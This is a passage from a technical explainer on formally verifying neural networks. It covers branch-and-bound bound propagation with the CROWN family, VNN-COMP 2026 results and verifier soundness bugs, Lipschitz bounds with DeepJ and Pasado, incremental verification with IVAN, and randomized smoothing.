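| z₁ < 0 | ReLU(z₂) | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ + ReLU(z₂) | 3, so split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | z₁ | 2 |

Where z₁ is negative, its neuron outputs zero and the proof for that piece is finished. Where z₁ is positive, the upper line for z₂ still gives an upper bound of z₁ + z₂/2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Splitting this piece in two lowers the bound to 2 in both parts. The three finished pieces cover the whole square, so f is at most 2 everywhere.

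This procedure is branch and bound. The verifier bounds a piece, closes it if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits it again. In principle it always ends, because a piece in which every unstable neuron has been split is linear. The number of pieces can double with every split, though, so the method is practical only when most pieces close early. Much therefore depends on which neuron to split. Common strategies estimate how much each split would improve the bound, and some compute the actual bounds for a few promising candidates before choosing. (Ugare and colleagues reuse the finished tree of splits when the network changes.)

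### What the successors add

Three later methods make the bounds tighter, and the small network shows what each contributes.

α-CROWN chooses the slopes of the lower lines by optimisation. These lines matter when the aim is a lower limit on f. CROWN's area rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives f ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and hence a lower limit of −2. Fast-Lin's slope of one half gives −1, and a slope of 0 gives 0, which is the true minimum. So the area rule can do worse than the method it replaced, and here even worse than plain ranges, which also give 0. α-CROWN starts from some choice of slopes and improves them step by step along the gradient of the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

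β-CROWN makes the bound use what a split has established. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, point out that earlier bound propagation ignored this information. Suppose that in some other network, the limit for the piece with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 comes out as 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole square, this reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, a point that isn't in the piece. β-CROWN subtracts β(x₁ + x₂), with β at least 0. Inside the piece x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so the subtraction can only raise the expression, and the limit stays valid. With β = 1, only x₁ is left, and the limit drops from 3 to 1.

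The same technique also detects pieces that contain no inputs. For example, if a third neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), no input can turn it on while making both z₁ and z₂ negative. Ordinary bound propagation may keep splitting such an empty piece, but β-CROWN can lower the piece's limit indefinitely and so discard it.

Older verifiers handled split information by solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for each piece. These programs use the split information in full but are slow and hard to run on graphics processors. β-CROWN runs well on graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues report that it is up to a thousand times faster on a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems. If time runs out, the worst limit among the unfinished pieces is still a valid limit for the whole region.

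GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that hold for every real input but don't follow from the separate lines. If y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two neurons, then y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 everywhere in the square. CROWN's lines give only y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, because they treat each neuron on its own. Adding the first inequality as a cut proves f ≤ 2 without any splitting. Useful cuts are hard to find in a large network, and a later method, BICCOS, infers them from the branch-and-bound search.

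Zhang's team combines all of these in a verifier called α,β-CROWN. Another component, GenBaB, extends splitting to activation functions other than ReLU.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the field's annual competition. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool in each group scores 100.

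α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, and also won the smaller second track with full marks. It answered 3,164 of the main track's questions correctly, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The team had helped to write seven of the 24 groups, although other teams could propose their own and entrants voted on what to include.

Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several known techniques, including α-CROWN's optimised slopes, with its own branch-and-bound solver.

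Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 544 proofs, just over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of branch and bound, because several groups of questions excluded those that plain CROWN could settle.

α,β-CROWN's results on five of the groups show how uneven its reach is:

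| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

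The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, like the network on which Reluplex could take hours. α,β-CROWN answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, and many in about two seconds.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN answered 15 of its 18 questions in under 30 seconds and the other three in about 18 minutes. But those questions ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a small region leaves few neurons unstable. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, and 77 questions about them remained unanswered. Transformers use attention, which weighs parts of the input against one another and involves operations much harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. These transformers were also simplified, with two or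 three layers and about 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the allowed change was only one brightness level out of 255. However, the team had deliberately made the set of questions hard by removing those that plain CROWN-style bounds could prove or PGD could refute.

No tool produced a proof for the traffic-sign group, whose networks use weights or activations of only +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the group's 45 questions.

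Training a network so that its robustness can be proved also lowers its accuracy. Kaulen trained image classifiers with certified training, which makes their bounds tight, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, one network classified 57.19 per cent of unaltered images correctly and had certificates for 35.49 per cent. The best RobustBench entry at the same budget keeps 73.71 per cent accuracy under the strongest known attacks, but nobody has a proof for it. Slow verification explains little of this gap, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34 per cent of the images. The gap arises mainly because a network trained for tight bounds makes more mistakes. With a budget of 2/255, a similar network had 83.54 per cent clean accuracy and certificates for 66.04 per cent of images.

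### When a verifier is wrong

Even when a verification method is sound, its implementation can have bugs. The organisers recorded wrong answers from eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Of NeuralSAT's errors, 86 came from one group of sentence classifiers, where they cancelled the points for 963 correct answers. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's 955 errors came mostly from a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

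Nobody knows the right answer to most questions in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to check whether it breaks the property. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. This matters for the vision transformer group, which a tool called ACT won by reporting proofs for all 200 questions, usually in about a second each. Ladner and colleagues warn that this group may not expose unsound verifiers, because its creators had removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other groups, so although its 200 proofs may all be correct, α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are the safer figure.

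Zhang's team contributed SoundnessBench to catch such errors. It is a set of questions with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was also there.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers keep a limited number of digits. Even the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if a program adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A network does millions of such additions, so when the margin is almost zero, one program may compute a positive number and another a negative one for the same image.

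Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the rules slightly, including inputs just outside the region. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the loosened one, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly inside the region and ran it through a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly broke the property, the counterexample counted in full, and any tool that had reported a proof lost 150 points. If the output broke the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but tools that had reported a proof lost none. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference software also rounds its results.

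### How far this is from a language model

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) cites GPT-NeoX-20B, an open language model from 2022 with 20 billion parameters. It has about 145 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and more than 260,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition. The vision transformers are the fairer comparison because language models are also built on attention. Many later language models are far larger than GPT-NeoX-20B.

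The competition does include text, in the group of sentence classifiers on which NeuralSAT lost so many points. These classifiers have about 4,000 parameters. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions to chatbots. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the perturbation region is a box around the lists for various rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier and the points inside each box, not the language model that produced the numbers or a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

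## Jacob Laurel's DeepJ: bounding how fast a network's output can change

Jacob Laurel's tool DeepJ bounds how fast a network's scores can change as the angle of an image changes. Rotation depends only on that one number, so a box, which lets each pixel vary independently within a range, describes it poorly. Rotating a handwritten 7 by a few degrees turns some pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to white. A box wide enough to contain the rotated image also contains nearly every other image, including clear 1s and 9s, so no verifier could certify it.

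### From a slope to a guarantee

Write t for the angle, or for an amount of fog or contrast, and m(t) for the margin of the right answer over one rival. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for m on a range if

|m(t) − m(s)| ≤ L·|t − s| for every t and s in the range.

As explained earlier, the answer is safe against any change smaller than the margin divided by L. *RecurJac* gives the rule for several rivals. The answer y stays the same for every change smaller than

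min( R, min over j ≠ y of (f_y − f_j)/L_j ).

Here f_j is the score of answer j, L_j is a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the scores of y and j, and R is the size of the region in which these constants hold. If the division gives 0.03 but the constants hold only for changes up to 0.02, the guarantee covers only changes up to 0.02.

A global constant holds for all inputs and needs no R. The quickest way to get one is to work out how much each layer can amplify a change and multiply the results. In the small network from the discussion of CROWN, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first layer can double a change in the inputs and the second can double it again, so the product is 4. The true constant is 2, because no single change in the inputs is doubled in both sums. More layers can make the overestimate larger. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still describes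 the product as quick to compute but typically loose, and exact local constants as feasible only for small networks. DeepJ computes something in between, a guaranteed upper limit on a local constant.

### Functions with corners

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of a pixel's brightness can also jump as an image is altered. Raising the contrast can brighten a pixel until it reaches white, where its brightness stops changing. To rotate an image, a program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four old pixels around the point it came from. As the angle grows, that point crosses into a different group of four, and the slope of the new pixel's brightness can jump there even though the brightness itself doesn't.

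A ReLU has no derivative at zero. Standard software returns some number between 0 and 1 for the slope there, which is good enough for training but not for a proof. The Clarke Jacobian replaces the missing derivative with a set. This set contains the limits of the derivatives at nearby points where the function is differentiable, and everything between those limits. For a ReLU at zero the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1].

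A version of the mean value theorem, which *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses for local Lipschitz constants, connects the Clarke set to the guarantee. It states that the difference between a function's values at t and s equals t − s times some member of the Clarke set at a point between them. If no member is larger than L in size, L is a Lipschitz constant.

The usual rules of calculus hold for these sets only in a weakened form. For example, |t| − |t| is always zero, so its slope is zero. But each term has the set [−1, 1] at t = 0, and applying the subtraction rule gives [−2, 2]. The result can be too wide but never too narrow, which is what soundness requires.

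DeepJ also accepts formulas that switch between two cases, if both cases give the same value where they meet. Laurel and colleagues show that no algorithm can check this in general, so the user has to ensure it.

### Dual numbers and dual intervals

A dual number a + bε holds a value a and a slope b. Here ε is a marker that obeys the rule ε² = 0, not an attacker's budget. Evaluating a formula at t + ε gives its value and derivative at t in one pass. For example, (3 + ε)² = 9 + 6ε, so t² has value 9 and slope 6 at t = 3.

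DeepJ replaces both numbers with intervals. The dual interval [a, b] + [c, d]ε states that the value stays between a and b, and the derivative between c and d, throughout the range. Combining it with a second dual interval, [e, f] + [g, h]ε, follows three main rules:

- Sum: [a + e, b + f] + [c + g, d + h]ε.
- Product: [a, b]·[e, f] + ([a, b]·[g, h] + [c, d]·[e, f])ε. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends.
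- Maximum: if one value interval lies wholly above the other, keep that dual interval. If they overlap, the result is [max(a, e), max(b, f)] + [min(c, g), max(d, h)]ε, because either derivative could be the relevant one.

The product rule is the one from school calculus, and the maximum rule covers ReLU.

### An example with two pixels

Laurel and colleagues work through a tiny network whose input is an image of two pixels, with brightness 0.95 and 0.2. The contrast change turns a pixel x into

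x′ = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α))).

At α = 0 the image is unchanged, and larger values make bright pixels brighter and dark ones darker. The analysis covers α between 0 and 0.1, so α enters as [0, 0.1] + [1, 1]ε. Each neuron applies the smooth function tanh to the sum or the difference of its two inputs.

| Quantity | Value | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel before clipping | [0.9, 1.05] | [0.4, 0.62] |
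| First pixel after clipping | [0.9, 1] | [0, 0.62] |
| Second pixel | [0.15, 0.22] | [−0.43, −0.25] |
| Hidden neuron, sum of the pixels | [0.78, 0.84] | [−0.17, 0.14] |
| Hidden neuron, difference of the pixels | [0.59, 0.69] | [0.13, 0.68] |
| First output, sum of the hidden neurons | [0.88, 0.91] | [−0.01, 0.19] |
| Second output, difference of the hidden neurons | [0.09, 0.24] | [−0.84, 0.012] |

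The first pixel's value interval extends past 1, so the pixel might be clipped. A clipped pixel has slope 0, so the derivative interval widens from [0.4, 0.62] to [0, 0.62]. In fact the pixel reaches 1 only at the end of the range, and its slope is never below 0.45. The error comes from the division, where interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as unrelated although both depend on α.

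The last two rows contain the guarantee. As α goes from 0 to 0.1, the first output can fall by at most 0.001 and rise by at most 0.019. The second can fall by at most 0.084 and rise by at most 0.0012. Direct calculation shows that the first output rises by about 0.010 and the second falls by about 0.041, so the limits on that rise and fall are roughly twice the real changes.

The first output starts about 0.72 ahead, and its lead can shrink by at most about 0.002. Here the value intervals alone prove that it stays ahead, and the derivatives also bound how much the lead can change. The largest absolute derivative, 0.84, is the Lipschitz constant for the pair of outputs. Both derivative intervals contain zero, so DeepJ can't prove that either output steadily rises or falls.

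### Tests on image classifiers

To test DeepJ, Laurel and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and three on CIFAR-10. They measured the effect of haze, which moves every pixel towards white, of contrast, and of rotation by up to 18 degrees either way. The largest network had more than 62,000 neurons and classified 79.58 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. On a 14-core processor, DeepJ took a median of about 15 seconds to analyse 100 images for haze or contrast on this network, and 84 seconds for rotation. Splitting the range into 25 pieces and keeping the largest constant gave tighter results, but took about 6 minutes for haze or contrast and 15 minutes for rotation.

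No earlier tool could analyse these image changes and the network together, so the team compared DeepJ's constants with a simple baseline, the local constant of the image change multiplied by the global constant of the network. DeepJ's constants were smaller in every test, often by several powers of ten.

The constants were still very large. For rotation on the largest network, the plotted values start at roughly a billion. If the margin can shrink by a billion per radian, a margin of 10 guarantees the answer only for rotations of up to a hundred-millionth of a radian.

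In a second experiment, the team looked for the widest range over which the right answer's score provably keeps rising or keeps falling. For changes in contrast on a mid-sized MNIST network, the average width was 0.018. For rotation on the large CIFAR-10 network, it was about a millionth of a degree. The ranges may be narrow partly because the scores really do fluctuate, but bounds this loose would give narrow ranges even if the scores changed smoothly.

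An optional version of DeepJ also accounts for the rounding errors that affect other verifiers. It takes about three to four times as long and gives nearly the same constants.

### Derivatives for every pixel at once

DeepJ needs one pass through the network for each changing parameter. A rotation takes one pass, but letting all the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image vary separately would take 3,072. RecurJac, Huan Zhang's earlier method, suits the second case because it works backwards from the scores and bounds the derivatives for all pixels together.

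RecurJac first uses CROWN or a similar method to bound each neuron's range, which shows whether the neuron's slope is 0, 1 or unknown. It then bounds the derivatives layer by layer. Where a later derivative has a known sign, RecurJac can fix an unknown slope at its worst-case value and fold the neuron into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a shallower network to bound. But it has no rule for operations such as the division in the contrast formula, so it can't analyse contrast or rotation.

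Shi, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, improved on RecurJac by applying CROWN's sloping lines to the derivatives. Suppose the derivative J from later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and a neuron's slope s is anywhere from 0 to 1. RecurJac bounds the product s·J between −1.5 and 1.5, whatever J is. The new method bounds it between the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, so at J = −1.5 the upper limit is 0 instead of 1.5. The paper proves that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. Branch and bound can then reduce the computed Lipschitz constants further.

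| Network | Product of layers | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 |

These are average constants for 100 test images. Only the 397 was computed with branch and bound, and without it the figure was 688. RecurJac's own program couldn't handle the two larger networks, so Shi and colleagues rebuilt its bounds inside their tool. These figures can't be compared with DeepJ's, which measure change per radian or per unit of haze rather than per unit of pixel brightness.

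Derivative bounds can also prove properties unrelated to attacks. For a network that predicts whether someone has a high income, Shi and colleagues proved for 98 of 100 people that the predicted chance rises with weekly working hours. With RecurJac, the number was 95.

### Zonotopes and Pasado

Interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between quantities. If α lies between 0 and 0.1, it gives α − α the range [−0.1, 0.1]. Zonotopes preserve these dependencies by representing every value and derivative as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For example, α becomes 0.05 + 0.05u, and the two copies of u cancel in α − α, giving 0. Each nonlinear step adds a new unknown to cover its approximation error.

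Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, tested this on MNIST digits under haze. At best, zonotopes gave constants 6 times tighter than intervals did on a three-layer network, 31 times tighter on four layers and 216 times tighter on five. On a network of 4,106 neurons, the largest gain was 11,850 times, and zonotopes took 0.58 seconds per image while intervals took 0.12. For very small amounts of haze, the two methods gave similar constants because there was little error to remove.

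Zonotopes still bound one operation at a time, and derivatives involve many. The quotient rule alone contains four nonlinear operations, each with its own error. Pasado, which Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, introduced, bounds the whole rule in one go:

1. Calculate the rule's result at sample points in the region.
2. Fit a flat surface to these results by linear regression.
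3. Find the largest gap between the surface and the true result anywhere in the region.
4. Move one copy of the surface up by that gap and another down, so that the true result always lies between them.

The third step makes the method sound, and the paper proves that this step only needs to check a small set of points, mostly on the region's boundary.

On MNIST under haze, Pasado's constants were up to 182 times tighter than those from zonotopes on the 4,106-neuron network, and up to 2,750 times tighter on a large convolutional network, where it was also slightly faster (191 seconds against 212). Pasado could also prove that, over a whole range of conditions, the temperature in a simple climate model after 12 steps rises with the starting temperature. The earlier analyses were too loose to prove this.

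The factor of 2,750 is little evidence that the constants are useful. On the same convolutional network, the two methods' constants differed by as much as 199 billion. If the ratio never exceeded 2,750, Pasado's own constant must have been at least 70 million where the difference was that large. With that constant, a margin of 10 would guarantee that the network's answer stays the same only for changes in haze of up to about 0.0000001.

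### Where the approach runs out

Laurel's doctoral dissertation, *Static analysis of differentiable programs* (2024), brings DeepJ, the zonotope construction and Pasado together in one framework. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing an exact local Lipschitz constant is NP-complete, so fast methods must still give somewhat loose bounds. The results above show how quickly this looseness grows with depth.

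DeepJ also takes more computation as the number of parameters grows. Each parameter needs its own pass, and splitting the parameters' ranges multiplies the work. Cutting two ranges into nine pieces each, for example, gives 81 combinations. DeepJ's tests combined at most two image changes. The method suits changes such as fog or a tilted camera, which one or two parameters can roughly describe, but not an attacker who may place stickers of any pattern.

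Words can't change by degrees, so text has no obvious parameter to vary and no slope to bound. Researchers have studied Lipschitz-style guarantees for programs that process strings, measuring distance by the number of changed characters. But that number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because a polite rewording can replace nearly every character and keep the meaning, while adding "not" adds only three letters and reverses it.

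*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring distances between properties of the data instead. In one example, a simple malware detector counts how often a suspicious pattern appears in a file, and reordering the file's bytes must not change its classification. Applying this to a chatbot would require a computable property that all rewordings of a request share. The paper's proof rules are for programs in a small imperative language, and nobody has yet used them on a language model.

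## Shubham Ugare's incremental verification: keeping a proof when the network changes

CROWN and DeepJ analyse a network with one fixed set of weights, but developers often change the weights after training. They may quantize the network, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the network runs faster on a phone. They may also prune it by setting small weights to zero, or fine-tune it by training it a little more. After any of these changes, the certificate for the original network no longer applies.

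The small network from the discussion of CROWN shows why. Branch and bound proved that f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2, and the network counted as safe if its output stayed below 2.5. That proof no longer applies once retraining changes the weights. If retraining multiplies the first layer's weights by 1.1, the maximum rises to 2.2 and the network is still safe, but if it multiplies them by 1.3, the maximum rises to 2.6 and the network is unsafe.

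A developer can verify the new network from scratch, but doing so for dozens of compressed versions takes a lot of computation. Shubham Ugare's methods produce certificates with less computation by reusing work done on the old network, but they do not make networks more robust. If rounding the weights has made an attack possible, these methods can at most find it sooner.

### Reusing the case splits

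In 2023, Ugare and colleagues presented IVAN, a tool that works with verifiers that use branch and bound. It records the first proof as a specification tree. The root is the original verification problem, every split adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases the verifier could settle without further splitting.

The old bounds don't apply to the new weights, but the leaves of the old tree still cover the whole region, because every input turns a given neuron either on or off, whatever the weights. IVAN can therefore skip the root and start from the leaves. When the weights of the small network grow by a factor of 1.1, verification from scratch computes five bounds: one for the whole square, two after the first split and two after the second. IVAN computes only three, one for each leaf of the old tree. Bounding each leaf gives 2.2, which completes the proof.

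A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so this saves just under half of the bounding calls, plus the time spent choosing splits. To save more, IVAN also shortens the tree:

1. Score every split in the old proof by how much it raised the lower limit on the margin, using whichever of the two cases improved less.
2. Remove splits that score below a threshold. In place of each one, keep the branch whose limit improved less and discard the other.
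3. Bound the leaves of the shortened tree, using the new weights.
4. Split any leaf that remains unsettled. Choose the neuron by combining the verifier's usual estimate with that neuron's average score in the old proof.

The network in the paper's toy example has two inputs and four ReLU neurons. Verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine bounding calls, and reusing the old proof's tree unchanged takes five. The first split in that tree had helped little, so IVAN removes it along with one of its branches. The remaining tree has three leaves, and completing the proof takes three calls.

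Removing splits can't lead to a false proof, although a poorly chosen tree can make verification slower. Each remaining split keeps both of its cases, so the leaves still cover the whole region, and IVAN recomputes the bounds for every leaf.

### How much time IVAN saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers after rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits. They also tried random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 per cent to every weight. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than verification from scratch. Figures below 1 mean it was slower.

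| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

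For rounded weights, Ugare and colleagues report geometric mean speedups of 2.4 times on the image classifiers and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The gain shrinks as the new network differs more from the old one, because the old splits become less suitable. With random changes of 10 per cent, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks.

The largest speedup, 43 times, comes from one question about the smallest network. Verification from scratch took 75.54 seconds, while IVAN took 1.73 because it cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28, only 14 of which needed a bounding call. The speedup was below 1.2 times for 83 other questions about the same network, but this matters little in practice because IVAN needed only 16 seconds for all 83. The method helps most with hard questions, which have large trees.

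For the image classifiers, IVAN's baseline was a verifier that solves a linear program for each case, an older and slower approach than α,β-CROWN's. The speedups therefore don't show that IVAN would be faster than α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor.

### When the old tree is certain to work

Ugare and colleagues also prove that the unshortened tree remains sufficient if only the last layer changes, and by a small enough amount. Let m be the smallest margin that the old proof guarantees in any leaf, and η the greatest length (the square root of the sum of squares) of the list of numbers entering the last layer. Let C hold the coefficients that define the margin. The old tree then proves the property for the new network whenever

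‖E‖ ≤ m / (‖C‖ · η),

where E holds the changes to the weights and ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squares. The reason is that such changes can move the margin by at most ‖C‖ · ‖E‖ · η.

Suppose that m is 0.3 and η is 10. The margin is one score minus another, so C contains a 1 and a −1 and has length √2. The limit on ‖E‖ is then about 0.021. If the last layer has 1,000 weights and all of them change equally, each can change by only about 0.0007. The theorem doesn't cover quantization, which usually alters every layer, so the evidence for using IVAN there is the measured speedups.

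### Later rivals

IVAN does not prioritise the leaves most likely to contain an attack. In April 2025, *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (not including Huan Zhang), introduced a tool called Olive that does. Olive starts with leaves that lie deep in the tree and have strongly negative bounds. A negative bound deep in the tree is less likely to result only from loose approximation, and one real counterexample is enough to disprove the property being verified.

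They compared the tools on 1,445 questions about 15 pruned or quantized networks. Where a counterexample existed, Olive was usually much faster than IVAN, in one case more than 400 times faster. Where the property held, the two took about the same time, since every leaf then needs a proof and the order in which they are checked hardly matters. But for ten of the 15 networks, IVAN solved more questions than Olive among those on which plain branch and bound had run out of time.

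The same tests included α,β-CROWN, which verified each network from scratch. It ran 0.98 to 2.28 times as fast as plain branch and bound, while IVAN ran 1.59 to 3.59 times as fast. But Zhang and colleagues report using a machine with 60 virtual processors and do not mention a graphics processor, the hardware on which α,β-CROWN performs best.

A verifier can also reuse earlier work when it checks the same network repeatedly, as in the search for the largest safe distance around an image. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores the combinations of on and off neurons for which it has already ruled out an attack. If no attack within a distance of 0.05 turns one neuron on and another off, no attack within 0.03 does either, so a search at the smaller distance can skip that combination. This made the search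 for safe distances on a digit classifier 1.35 times faster. In tests on a spacecraft docking system, where the verifier repeatedly cut the input region into smaller parts, it made verification 1.92 times faster.

The stored combinations are facts about particular weights, so they may be false for a compressed network. IVAN avoids this problem by keeping only the list of cases and proving each one again.

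### Proof templates and their limits

Before IVAN, Ugare worked on reusing a different part of a proof. Marc Fischer and colleagues had introduced a way to share proofs between questions about one network, and in 2022 Ugare, Singh and Misailovic extended this method to compressed versions of the network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe both methods and test the limits of sharing between questions.

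Suppose a verifier has shown that the network answers "7" whenever each neuron in the third layer stays within a given range. This set of ranges is a template. For the next question about the same image, the verifier computes the ranges only as far as the third layer. If the new ranges all lie inside the template, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

This is useful when verifying one image takes thousands of proofs. An attacker who may change any three pixels of a 28-by-28 image of a digit can choose those pixels in about 80 million ways. A proof that allows 100 chosen pixels to vary freely covers 161,700 of these choices, but verifying a single image this way can still take tens of thousands of proofs.

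If a network has seven similar layers, a template placed after the third can save four sevenths of the work on each question that matches it. If 80 per cent of the questions match, the total saving is about 46 per cent, a speedup of about 1.8 times, not counting the time needed to build and check templates. Placing the template at a later layer produces more matches but leaves less work to skip.

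Das and colleagues tested templates on 750,000 questions per network. Placing the templates at the same layers as in earlier work made verification 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast where enough questions matched. Where almost none did, the wasted checks made verification up to about 14 per cent slower. Match rates depended heavily on how the network was trained. Several networks with certified training had high rates, but no questions matched for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

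They attribute this to unstable neurons, which could be either on or off within the region. A template must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any question it covers. If changing different pixels makes different neurons unstable, a template wide enough for most questions is too loose to prove anything.

Das and colleagues' own tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample questions per image and then either chooses the layers or turns templates off. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed choice of layers, and it slowed verification by no more than about 4 per cent where templates were useless. Das and colleagues did not compress any of the networks, so their results don't directly measure how well templates transfer from an old network to a new one.

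### Randomized smoothing

The methods described so far track ranges for individual neurons, which becomes hard in large networks. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put forward in this form in 2019, needs only the network's answers. It builds a new "smoothed" classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

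The noise added to each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that the network gives the top answer for a noisy copy, and p_B an upper limit for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change δ with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. In practice, p_B is set to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

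With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.282 and the radius is 0.641. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an attacker could reach this radius on a CIFAR-10 image by changing all 3,072 colour values by about three brightness levels out of 255, or by changing one value by 0.641.

The formula describes the worst case, in which all the noisy copies with a different answer lie on one side of a flat boundary. If they make up 10 per cent of the copies, the boundary is 1.282 standard deviations, or 0.641, from the image. Moving the image that far towards the boundary puts half of its noisy copies on each side, so the top answer loses its majority. No other arrangement of the wrong answers lets a smaller change do this.

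Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it:

1. Run the network on a small set of noisy copies to guess the top answer.
2. Run it on a much larger new set and count how often that answer occurs.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p_A from the count.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, report the answer and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

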